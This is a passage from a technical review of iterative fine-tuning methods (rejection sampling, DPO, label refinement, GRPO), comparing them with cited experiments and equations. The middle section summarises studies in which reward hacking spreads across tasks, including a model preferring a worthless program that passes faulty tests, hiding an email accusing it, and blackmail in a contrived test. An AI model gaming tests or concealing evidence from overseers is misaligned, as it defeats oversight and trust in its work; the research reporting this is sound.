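Running more rounds is equivalent to weakening a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, so the number of rounds controls how far the model moves even if the loss has no KL term. The equivalent penalty has a weight of 1 after one round and 0.05 after 20. With a small $K$, each round moves the model less, because no image's probability can grow more than $K$-fold per round.

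In the rejection-sampling version, Russo's result about the size of an improvement, applied to whole responses, gives the exact rise in the average acceptance rate from one round:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1}}[a]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[a]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(a)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[a]}$$

In the three-way example, the first round gains 0.123/0.3025, or about 41 percentage points. After three rounds, nearly every response has an acceptance probability of 0.90 or 0.95, so little variance remains and progress is slow. Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar lower bound on the gain when choosing among $K$ samples. They also prove that the variance of the reward eventually vanishes and that the policy converges to the starting distribution restricted to its highest-reward outputs, which in the example are the exploits. If several outputs share the highest reward, they keep their relative proportions,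 so the theory doesn't predict collapse to a single response.

In one experiment, researchers trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability of "airplane", the generator ended up producing almost only airplanes. They then used the classifier's confidence in its most likely class as the reward. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became steadily more uneven. A language model used as a judge could have a similar effect if one style is easier for it to assess.

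Mixing reference data into every round limits the drift. When Ferbach and colleagues mixed one part filtered images with two parts real ones, class proportions stayed roughly even, and the average reward rose before levelling off. They also prove a bound on the distance from the reference distribution. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of curated to reference data,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le-\log\big(1-\lambda(K-1)\big)$$

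If each curated example is chosen from four samples and there is one curated example for every five reference examples, the divergence is at most 0.92 nats. The bound applies only when curated examples make up less than $1/K$ of the data (equivalently, $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$). Most positive-only training uses a far larger share, so the bound rarely applies.

What the reference data contain also matters. Suppose half of each round's data in the three-way example consists of unfiltered samples from the original model. The policy then settles at about 45% correct responses, 14% exploits and 41% plain errors. This stops exploits from taking over but keeps reintroducing the original mistakes. If the added half instead consists of correct solutions that a person has checked, the exploiting share eventually falls by almost half each round. In this idealised model, exploits die out whenever the share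 of trusted solutions exceeds

$$1-\frac{a_{\text{correct}}}{a_{\text{exploit}}}$$

For acceptance rates of 0.90 and 0.95, 5.3% trusted data is enough. If the label accepted only half of the correct responses, the threshold would be 47%. Correcting a slightly biased label therefore takes much less trusted data than correcting a badly biased one. A network that fits the data imperfectly may need more.

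Keeping all the accepted responses from earlier rounds slows both the benefits and the harms. If every round contributes equally to the accumulated set, three rounds in the example give 70% correct responses, 20% exploits and 10% plain errors, compared with 77%, 23% and 0.4% when the data is replaced each round. Much of the case for accumulation comes from experiments without a filter. Sumit and colleagues cite Gerstgrasser et al. and Bertrand et al. as finding that keeping real data alongside generated data prevents collapse, but a set made up only of a model's own accepted responses contains no real data.

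*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) later repeated the CIFAR-10 loop with an attacker who manipulates the choices, and found that a limited amount of real data does not defend against the attack. This fits the threshold above, since an attacker can make the acceptance rates differ by much more than an ordinary label would. Yi and colleagues (2025), cited by Sumit and colleagues, showed that gains from an external verifier level off or reverse over rounds unless the verifier is perfectly reliable.

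### How exploits spread to other tasks

The formulas so far treat each prompt separately. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to exploit the label on one task can make it more likely to exploit labels on others. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024) tested this with expert iteration on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The researchers built eight sets of multiple-choice tasks in which the highest-scoring answer was dishonest, unhelpful or harmful. They used four sets for training, including tasks that rewarded telling people what they already believed. The other four tested for more serious misbehaviour. In one, the model chose between a sound program that failed a faulty test and a worthless one that passed every test. In another, it acted as an email assistant and could hide a message accusing it of wrongdoing.

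Before expert iteration, the researchers fine-tuned the model to reason in a scratchpad that did not count toward its score. In each of 15 rounds, the model then wrote five responses to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones, using 100 examples from each training set. They added no outside demonstrations of hacking during these rounds. By the end, the model exploited the score 2.6 times as often as before on the four test sets. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on the email task to 19 points on the choice between programs.

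After training, the model also reasoned more often about what its user or grader believed and how someone would evaluate its response. The researchers suggest that such reasoning transfers because it earns high scores on many tasks, whereas a trick specific to one task helps only on that task. Similarly, in the perfect-labels experiment, training made test-focused reasoning more common even though the accepted programs were honest solutions.

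The 2.6-fold figure compares the model before and after training, so it doesn't separate the effect of rewarding hacks from the effect of 15 rounds of fine-tuning. A separate experiment, which trained or prompted the model with synthetic high-scoring answers, had better controls. In that experiment, hacking on new tasks was 1.3 to 2.0 times as common as under the strongest baseline, which could be the untreated model or one given honest and helpful answers. The expert-iteration prompts were also all exploitable, unlike those in an ordinary training set, and the model was far weaker than current ones. The expert-iteration experiment shows that rounds of positive-only fine-tuning can spread hacking to new tasks, but its figures are a poor estimate of how much hacking would spread in a typical run.

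Other results support the general finding. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, by Taylor, Chua and colleagues, fine-tuned models on demonstrations of low-stakes hacks. The models learned new hacks and, in some cases, other misaligned behaviour. Reinforcement learning can have similar effects. In the four test environments of *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, some shortcuts became more common while the normal score held steady or improved, and some spread through further training.

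A trait can spread even if it doesn't help a response pass. With perfect fitting, its share changes in one round by

$$\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,a)}{\mathbb{E}[a]}$$

where $z$ is 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for the others. Suppose 30% of responses mention the grader, and 60% of those pass, compared with 50% of the rest. After one round, 34% of responses mention the grader. This happens whether thinking about the grader improves the answers or is merely more common on prompts that the model finds easy. In the second case, a developer can reduce the effect by giving each prompt equal weight.

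Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Its tests use reinforcement-learning pipelines, so they are only indirect evidence about accept-only rounds. *Physics of RL* uses a simpler mathematical model to study when training favours reasoning about reward over separate habits for each task. In that model, more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even when it starts out rare. The same argument could apply to accept-only rounds if the labels on many tasks shared exploitable flaws.

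Filtering out responses that visibly show a trait may not stop it from passing between rounds. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied traits that a version of Google's Gemini had picked up in fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed these two traits, while deleting the prompts did not. In a repeated run, the previous round's model writes the responses, so its habits may carry over even if the next round starts from clean weights. If a trait persists after filtering, the developer could have an earlier model, or one without the trait, write the next round's responses.

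## Comparison with training on preference pairs

Training on preference pairs uses the failed responses that positive-only training discards. This often improves a model faster when the comparisons are reliable, but it can also make the model less likely to produce good responses. When the comparisons are unreliable, using them to correct the training examples can work better.

### What a pair adds

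The DPO loss depends on one number per pair, the margin $m=h(y_w)-h(y_l)$. It measures how far the better response has gained on the worse one relative to the reference model. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

A training step pushes the better response up and the worse one down with equal weight, scaled by $\sigma(-\beta m)$. With $\beta=0.1$, this factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 at a margin of 10 nats, 0.12 at 20 and 0.007 at 50. Pairs that the model already separates by a wide margin therefore have little further effect. The likelihood loss has no such factor, although its effect also shrinks as an accepted response's tokens become nearly certain.

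The factor rises towards 1 when the model ranks the response marked as worse above the other, and is 0.88 at a margin of −20. DPO therefore makes its largest updates on these pairs, which helps when the label is right but also makes labelling errors most harmful here.

Pairs can also help when neither response is good. Suppose one answer contains one error and another contains two. A pass-or-fail filter discards both, while a best-of-two rule keeps the first. Likelihood training on the first then teaches the model to repeat that answer's error. DPO instead trains on the difference between the answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that preference training can improve a model even when the chosen responses are weak.

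### How the better response can become less likely

The DPO loss falls whenever the margin grows, even if both responses become less likely. A pair with $h$ values of +10 and −10 has the same loss as one with −10 and −30. In the second case, both responses have lost probability to other responses, which may be worse than either.

Training on a preference between two single tokens does not always make the better one more likely. It would if training could change each token's logit separately, but tokens share the network's parameters. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden state, and each token's logit is the dot product of that hidden state and the token's own vector. A change to the hidden state therefore changes all the logits at once.

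Suppose "No" has the vector (1, 0), "Never" has (1.5, 1) and "Yes" has (−1, 0), and "No" is labeled as preferred to "Never". The table shows one step of size 1 that changes only the hidden state. The step omits the factor in front of the DPO gradient.

| Training step | "No" (better) | "Never" (worse) | "Yes" (not in the pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
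| Likelihood of "No" | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Both together | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The DPO step adds the difference between the two vectors, (−0.5, −1), to the hidden state. "No" and "Never" both point away from "Yes", but "Never" points further away, so subtracting it moves the hidden state towards "Yes". Likelihood training has the opposite problem, since it raises "Never" along with "No". Adding the two steps raises "No" and lowers "Never". But if "Yes" were the harmful answer, likelihood training alone would be the best of the three options in this example.

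In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern when they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, while "Yes" became more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and some of the lost probability moved to "No" and "Never".

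They then used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses and marked refusals as better than compliance, using a reward model to break ties. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so DPO had to make one refusal less likely. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Under pass-or-fail labels, both refusals would have passed, and positive-only training would not have pushed to lower the probability of either.

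Adding a likelihood term for the better response prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses had the least similar hidden states raised refusal rates further. In ordinary chat data, Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits separating the two responses did not predict which pairs would lower the better response's likelihood, but their measure based on hidden states did.

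### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan et al., 2024) added a likelihood term to DPO and trained Llama-2-70B-Chat over several rounds. Current models score far higher on the same tests, so the paper's scores are mainly of historical interest. The first round is still useful because it compares several losses on the same sampled responses.

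On GSM8K, each round sampled 30 solutions per problem, divided them by whether the final answer was correct, and formed ten pairs per problem. The human-written solution joined the correct set, so that it was never empty. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. Training continued from the current model, which also served as the reference model for that round. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

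with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. The likelihood term is weak at first. For a 200-token solution, it pushes the better response up with a weight of 1/200, or 0.005, while the DPO term starts at 0.05. But the DPO term fades as the margin grows, and the two are equal at a margin of about 29 nats. After that, the likelihood term contributes most of the upward push.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | MATH |
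|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Likelihood of correct responses, one round | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO, one round | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with likelihood term, one round | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| Two rounds | 78.0% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| Three rounds | 81.1% | 86.7% | 20.8% |
| Four rounds | 81.6% | – | – |

After one round, the combined loss beat positive-only training by 7.9 points on GSM8K and 5.0 on ARC-Challenge, but by only 0.9 on MATH. Plain DPO did worse than positive-only training on both mathematics sets. Fine-tuning on the correct responses before applying DPO didn't help on these sets either (60.3% on GSM8K and 10.5% on MATH), so the likelihood term had to be part of the preference loss.

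Pang and colleagues suggest that positive-only training fell behind because it also made incorrect responses more likely. On GSM8K, training on correct responses alone raised the log-probability of incorrect ones until it was close to that of the correct ones. This is consistent with the earlier example of two solutions that share an opening. Plain DPO widened the gap but made correct responses less likely. Training with both terms made correct responses more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

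More data didn't account for the gains from later rounds. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8% on GSM8K, compared with 78.0% after two ordinary rounds. Positive-only training with twice the data reached 66.9%. However, the positive-only runs lasted one round, while training on preference pairs reached 81.6% after four. Four rounds of positive-only training would probably have closed some of the 16-point gap between its 65.2% and that 81.6%.

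The likelihood term doesn't always help. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that performance fell when the term was added to an iterative form of DPO for models that solve mathematics problems over several turns. The term raised the log-probability of rejected responses as well as chosen ones. The researchers conclude that it helps mainly when the starting model has had too little supervised fine-tuning. A developer can check this by tracking both log-probabilities during a short run.

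### When fresh samples and downward pressure matter

DPO can train on a fixed set of pairs, while positive-only training can draw new samples every round. A comparison between them can therefore easily confound the effect of sampling from the current model with the effect of making bad responses less likely. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) varied both factors in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*.

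The main finding is that both choices matter most when the best responses are rare under the starting model. In one test, the reward favoured the shortest possible responses, which the model seldom wrote. With a fixed dataset, DPO shortened responses much more than likelihood training on the preferred responses did. In another test, the reward favoured responses of about average length, which the model already wrote often, and the two methods performed similarly.

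Suppose a model writes responses of 100, 200 and 300 words equally often, and the shorter response is always preferred. Keeping the shorter of two samples gives an average of 156 words. Likelihood training on a fixed set of these preferred responses can lower the model's average from 200 to 156, but no further. Drawing fresh samples from the new model and repeating the selection lowers it to 121, then 104. DPO can keep lowering the average using only the original pairs, because its loss keeps falling as short responses become more likely relative to long ones. In principle, the model could end up writing 100 words every time.

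Tajwar and colleagues found the same pattern for fresh samples alone. Sampling more often from the current model helped when the best responses were rare and made little difference when they were common. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, it also helped a likelihood method that gives more weight to responses with higher rewards. So part of the advantage doesn't require training on failures.

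When the model trained on the best of several responses, reusing each batch for a second training step worked better than taking one step, but taking many steps made the model worse. The researchers explain that likelihood training on old samples keeps the model close to the older policy that generated them.

In the artificial length tasks, DPO with fresh samples learned faster and reached a better result than either DPO on fixed data or likelihood training with fresh samples, except when good responses were already common. This is fairly direct evidence that pairs add a benefit beyond that of fresh samples. But length is easy for a reward model to assess, and a model can approach the shortest response gradually. On a mathematics problem with a pass rate of 0.001, by contrast, eight samples will almost always all fail, which gives neither an accepted response nor a pass-or-fail pair. Lowering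 the probability of failed responses could still help there, but the developer would need a method such as PMPO or KTO, which can use failures without pairing them.

On ordinary preference data, DPO raised the average reward more than likelihood training did for both a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and Mistral 7B. Likelihood training again made both preferred and rejected responses more likely in both models. DPO made both kinds of response less likely in Pythia, but in Mistral it made preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Mistral is larger, and its pairs often came from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Tajwar and colleagues think both differences helped DPO make the preferred responses more likely, which agrees with the later finding that DPO is most prone to making preferred responses less likely when they are similar to the rejected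 ones.

### Iterative Label Refinement

The results so far mostly assume that the response marked as better really is better. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested what happens when both the training examples and the comparisons contain many mistakes. They fine-tuned a small model to act as an unreliable supervisor. It wrote example answers (demonstrations) for training a larger model, and a second version of it compared pairs of answers.

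The larger model first trained on the faulty demonstrations. The researchers then used the supervisor's comparisons in two ways. One was several rounds of DPO on the larger model's own samples. The other was iterative label refinement (ILR), which uses comparisons to correct the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model on each half.
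2. Have each copy answer the prompts in the half it did not train on. This matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in examples it has already seen.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the current demonstration.
4. Replace demonstrations that lose the comparison, starting with those where the supervisor is most confident and changing at most 15% of the dataset.
5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the corrected dataset, then repeat.

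The comparisons determine which answers go into the dataset, but the loss is computed only on the winning answers. Unlike rejection-sampling fine-tuning, ILR keeps an example for every prompt, even if both candidates are wrong.

The supervisor doesn't have to be very accurate to improve the dataset. Suppose 35% of the demonstrations and 35% of the new answers are correct, independently of each other. Out of 100 prompts, about 23 have a correct new answer and a wrong demonstration, and another 23 have the reverse. If the supervisor picks the correct one 70% of the time, the dataset gains about 16 correct answers and loses about 7, so its accuracy rises from 35% to 44%. The 15% limit would spread this improvement over several rounds. If the supervisor guessed at random, the gains and losses would cancel out.

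The table gives GSM8K accuracy from Ye and colleagues' round-by-round results, with Gemma 2B supervising Mistral 7B. Conservative DPO (cDPO) is a version of DPO designed for noisy comparisons.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| DPO on pairs of new answers and demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
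| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

DPO got worse with each round, while ILR improved until the third. DPO declined even in the third row, where it used the same kind of comparison as ILR. ILR also did better than DPO with a 7-billion-parameter model supervising a 70-billion-parameter one on GSM8K, on writing database queries, and on a mixture of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests. Replacing demonstrations without asking the supervisor lowered performance in all four settings, so the comparisons were useful despite their errors.

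A smaller study used people instead of a model. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and another later replaced this with a correct explanation from the model. Over two rounds, ILR improved Llama 3 70B more than DPO did. With DPO, the model either improved slowly or improved quickly and then levelled off, depending on $\beta$.

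Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to conflicting requirements for how far the model should move. It has to change a lot to unlearn the errors in the demonstrations, which requires a small $\beta$, but a small $\beta$ also lets it learn the errors in the comparisons. Suppose that 70% of comparisons of a certain kind are right and the mistakes are random. The DPO loss is lowest when $\beta m=\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$, where the margin $m$ is the increase in the log-odds of the better response over the worse one. At $\beta=3$, this margin is 0.28 nats, which increases the odds by only a third. At $\beta=0.03$, it is 28 nats, which multiplies them by more than a trillion. Consistent mistakes are worse, because training then keeps moving the model in the wrong direction.

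Their experiments fit this account. Smaller values of $\beta$ worked best when the comparisons were based on the correct answers. When the comparisons were unreliable, small values reduced accuracy and only a narrow range of larger ones improved it. ILR avoids the conflict because each new model starts without the errors that the previous one learned. A wrong comparison leaves one bad example in the dataset, which a later round can replace.

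Restarting from the pretrained model every round may therefore explain much of ILR's advantage. In the main comparison, ILR did this, while DPO continued from a model that had already learned the faulty demonstrations. A fairer test of the two losses would restart both methods or neither. Pairs can still be a good choice, since DPO worked well when both the demonstrations and the comparisons were reliable. The researchers say ILR is unnecessary in that case. They also note that people rushing an easy task may make different mistakes from people facing a task they can't do.

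### Costs and risks over several rounds

When a verifier grades the samples, preference pairs require no extra labels, but they exclude some prompts. Positive-only training needs at least one success among a prompt's samples, while a pass-or-fail pair needs both a success and a failure. The chances of meeting each requirement with eight samples per prompt are as follows.

| Pass rate | At least one accepted response | At least one pair |
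|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 83% |
| 0.8 | Over 99% | 83% |
| 0.95 | Over 99% | 34% |
| 0.99 | Over 99% | 8% |

Pairs become scarce as a model improves, because it makes fewer errors to pair with correct answers. On ARC-Challenge, Pang and colleagues had about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, even though they raised the sampling temperature in the last round to produce more errors. Losing the easiest prompts may do little harm, since they teach the model little under either method. Pairs take more work when people label them, because a person has to read two responses for each comparison. DPO also processes two responses per example during training.

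Repeated DPO can be unstable. *PrefPI* (2026) applied it over several rounds to a diffusion model that generates trajectories, and found that the loss could fall because rejected samples got worse while preferred ones did not improve. Training became much more stable after limiting how strongly it pushed against rejected samples and changing how the reference model and stored samples were updated. Language models train differently, but the "No" and "Never" example shows the same weakness.

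The model each round starts from also affects the result. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), researchers gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a small set of examples showing a trait, such as a tendency to talk about luck, and then repeatedly trained it with DPO on new samples. When each round continued from the previous model, the trait usually persisted or grew, and some runs ended with an extreme version of it. Restarting from the initial model mostly prevented this. A fair comparison between DPO and fine-tuning on desirable examples only therefore needs the same starting point for both. Sentences also became much shorter in the DPO runs.

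Inconsistent preferences cause a different kind of instability. Suppose a group of users prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that iterative DPO can then oscillate without settling on a policy. This can't happen in the idealised positive-only loop with fixed acceptance rates, because those rates rank all three responses on one scale. But a positive-only run that keeps the winner of each comparison could also oscillate.

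The evidence on variety is mixed. *DIVE* (2025) argues that preference learning reduces variety and that this reduction accumulates over rounds. It proposes sampling more responses per question, keeping the samples from earlier rounds, and selecting varied examples from the larger pool. In *Progress or Regress?* (2024), alternating supervised fine-tuning with DPO raised LLaMA-2-70B's pass@1 on GSM8K but reduced the variety of its solutions. That experiment used both losses, so it doesn't show which one caused the reduction.

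However, DPO doesn't always reduce variety. *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) added a DPO step to each round of positive-only training. In the first round, this step barely changed the pass@1 of Flan-T5-Large, a small language model, but improved its pass@10 considerably. The model also produced more correct solutions for the next round of fine-tuning. These results fit the earlier point about penalising common mistakes.

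None of the experiments above isolates the effect of the loss on variety over several rounds, with the same samples and starting models for both methods. Xiong and colleagues included iterative DPO in their wider comparison of RAFT with reinforcement learning, which provides useful evidence on accuracy over many updates. The effect of the loss when labels are noisy has not been isolated either, because ILR changed the starting model as well as the loss. To test both effects, an experiment could train two copies of a model, one with each method, on a shared set of samples per round with the same labelling errors, and measure pass@1 and pass@k after every round.

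## Comparison with reinforcement learning that also penalises failures

Positive-only training comes within a point of GRPO in some experiments and falls more than ten points behind in others. The gap depends partly on how recently the model wrote its training samples and on how often it succeeded before training. Penalising failures also helps in some experiments where both methods use equally recent samples.

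*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, describes each method by where its samples come from and how heavily it weights each token's gradient. RFT samples once from the starting model and ignores failures, whereas GRPO samples from the current model and penalises them. Many comparisons change both properties at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a difference in results.

### Small gaps with fresh samples

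Xiong and colleagues trained two models on about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, the current model wrote four responses to each of 1,024 prompts. The researchers tuned each algorithm separately. The table shows average accuracy across three benchmarks.

| Method | Penalises failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
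| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8% | – |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ finished 0.2 points behind GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 points behind on Llama. Plain RAFT was 4.0 points behind on Qwen, so correcting for slightly old samples and clipping the updates closed almost all of that gap without training on failures. Iterative DPO did worse than plain RAFT, but it ran on a separate codebase, so that comparison is less direct.

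RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed at around iteration 100 and GRPO overtook it. By then, the entropy of RAFT++ had fallen much faster, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that it no longer produced varied enough reasoning to find better solutions. The wider upper clipping limit described earlier also slows this loss of entropy, so it may provide some of the same benefit as penalising failures.

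Xiong and colleagues also tested which failures are useful for training. They started from REINFORCE on the Llama model, with a reward of +1 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones. Dropping prompts whose four responses were all wrong improved the training reward more than any other single change. Such prompts are common. At a pass rate of 0.1, all four samples fail 66% of the time, and REINFORCE lowers the probability of all four with no better response to reinforce. Dropping prompts whose responses were all correct helped little. Dropping both kinds matched GRPO, scoring 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on Llama.

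The researchers conclude that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mainly because it gets no training signal from prompts for which every sampled answer is wrong. This can't explain why GRPO also outperforms RAFT, which gets no signal from those prompts either. It may not fully explain the lead over REINFORCE. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward also cancels the gradient from those prompts, but making only this change to REINFORCE did not improve the reward.

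### Adding failures to the same training loop

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, made a more direct test by adding failures to a repeated form of RFT. Their method, negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT), uses the fact that the old policy is a mixture of its successes and its failures. If $r$ is the pass rate and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy learning to imitate the successes, the implied distribution of failures is

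$$\pi_\theta^-(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)-r\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-r}$$

NFT raises the likelihood of accepted responses under $\pi_\theta$ and the likelihood of failed ones under $\pi_\theta^-$. In the four-response example, the pass rate is 0.6 and the failed response C has an old probability of 0.3. At the start, C's implied probability among the failures, under $\pi_\theta^-$, is also 0.3. Lowering the policy's probability of C to 0.1 raises the implied probability to 0.6, and lowering it to zero raises it to 0.75, which is C's true share of the failures. The loss on C therefore has a minimum, unlike the unbounded penalties described earlier. In practice, NFT works token by token. It also limits the size of the penalty, because stronger penalties made the model worse.

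Chen and colleagues compared the methods on a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, using the same data and infrastructure for each. They included DAPO, a version of GRPO that raises the upper clipping limit and drops prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong. The figures are averages over six benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 29.6% |
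| RFT, repeated | 48.3% | 52.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.9% | – |
| GRPO | 49.5% | – |
| DAPO | 51.2% | 59.9% |
| NFT | 51.7% | 59.2% |

Adding failures raised the score by 3.4 points on the smaller model and 6.4 on the larger one. This is good evidence that failures can help even when the samples are equally fresh. Still, RFT alone produced almost four fifths of NFT's gain on the 32-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues suggest that failures matter more in larger models, but their two models also differ in how much mathematics their earlier training included.

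Part of GRPO's advantage may come from the extra weight it gives to rare successes. With one success in eight samples, the success gets a weight of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. A positive-only loss can also give rare successes more weight, and Chen and colleagues found that giving more weight to hard prompts worked better than weighting all prompts equally.

### Accuracy over many attempts

Training methods that differ little in pass@1 can differ more in how much variety the model loses. Zhu and colleagues split the reinforcement-learning update into two parts and trained separate models on correct responses only and wrong responses only. They used 7,500 problems from MATH and sampled eight responses per prompt from the current model. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set.

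| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 83.7% | 91.6% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct responses only | 74.1% | 81.6% | 86.2% | 89.3% | 91.2% |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7% | 86.9% | 92.4% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 85.6% | 90.6% | 93.6% | 95.5% |

Training on correct responses alone raised pass@1 by 10.9 points but lowered pass@256 by 5.7. Zhu and colleagues say in summary that it fell below the untrained model beyond $k=8$, although on MATH it was already below at $k=4$. The loss at larger $k$ was smaller on the 2025 AIME competition, where correct-only training had the best pass@1 of any method (11.6%, against 10.3% for GRPO) and stayed within a point of the untrained model from $k=16$ to $k=128$.

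Training only on wrong responses kept entropy close to its original level. Surprisingly, it also raised pass@1 almost as much as GRPO did, through the token-level shifts described earlier. GRPO also lost some variety, and scored 1.4 points lower at pass@256 than the model did before training. Keeping the full penalty for failures but cutting the reward for successes to a tenth gave 76.6% at pass@1 and 96.7% at pass@256.

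Correct-only training did especially badly on Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without extended thinking. Zhu and colleagues trained the model with thinking turned off. GRPO and wrong-only training raised its pass@1 on MATH to 93.9% and 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores with thinking turned on. Correct-only training brought no improvement. The researchers suggest that it reinforced the model's usual way of answering and suppressed a better one it already had.

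### When the model rarely succeeds

Zhu and colleagues tested models that were already good at mathematics. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the split on tasks that were harder for their models. They trained on mathematics and on SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, using DAPO as the method that learns from both successes and failures.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic |
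|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 32.5% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Correct responses only | 70.3% | 35.7% | 24.8% | 13.0% |
| Wrong responses only | 68.7% | 36.9% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Both | 71.0% | 38.6% | 42.6% | 21.0% |

On the puzzles, correct responses were much more useful for training than wrong ones, and training on wrong responses alone taught the models nothing. This makes sense if a model has many wrong approaches and few right ones. If it is equally likely to choose any of 100 approaches and only one works, ruling out a single wrong approach raises its chance of success only from 1% to 1.01%. But Qwen scored 17.8 points lower when trained on correct responses alone than when trained on both.

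Wu and colleagues draw the dividing line by whether the model is already proficient at the task, measured by pass@k. They class Llama as weak at mathematics, yet on MATH-500 it did slightly better when learning from wrong responses than from correct ones. The class of weak models is probably too broad, because a model that succeeds a third of the time is very different from one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

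Training on either signal alone can also fail. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested this on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. With correct responses only, Qwen3-8B-Base began to guess answers without working through the problem, and its reward fell sharply before recovering. With wrong responses only, it eventually produced garbled text, because training kept moving probability away from likely tokens without directing it to any particular alternatives. A distilled 7-billion-parameter reasoning model got worse with either signal alone and improved only with both. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best when successes had half the weight of failures, whereas Zhu and colleagues gave successes a tenth of the weight.

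### A pre-registered comparison with few prompts

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested whether GRPO's advantage comes from the prompts it learns from. GRPO learns only from groups with mixed outcomes, so in effect it trains on prompts of intermediate difficulty. If this selection explains its advantage, RFT should match GRPO when trained on those prompts.

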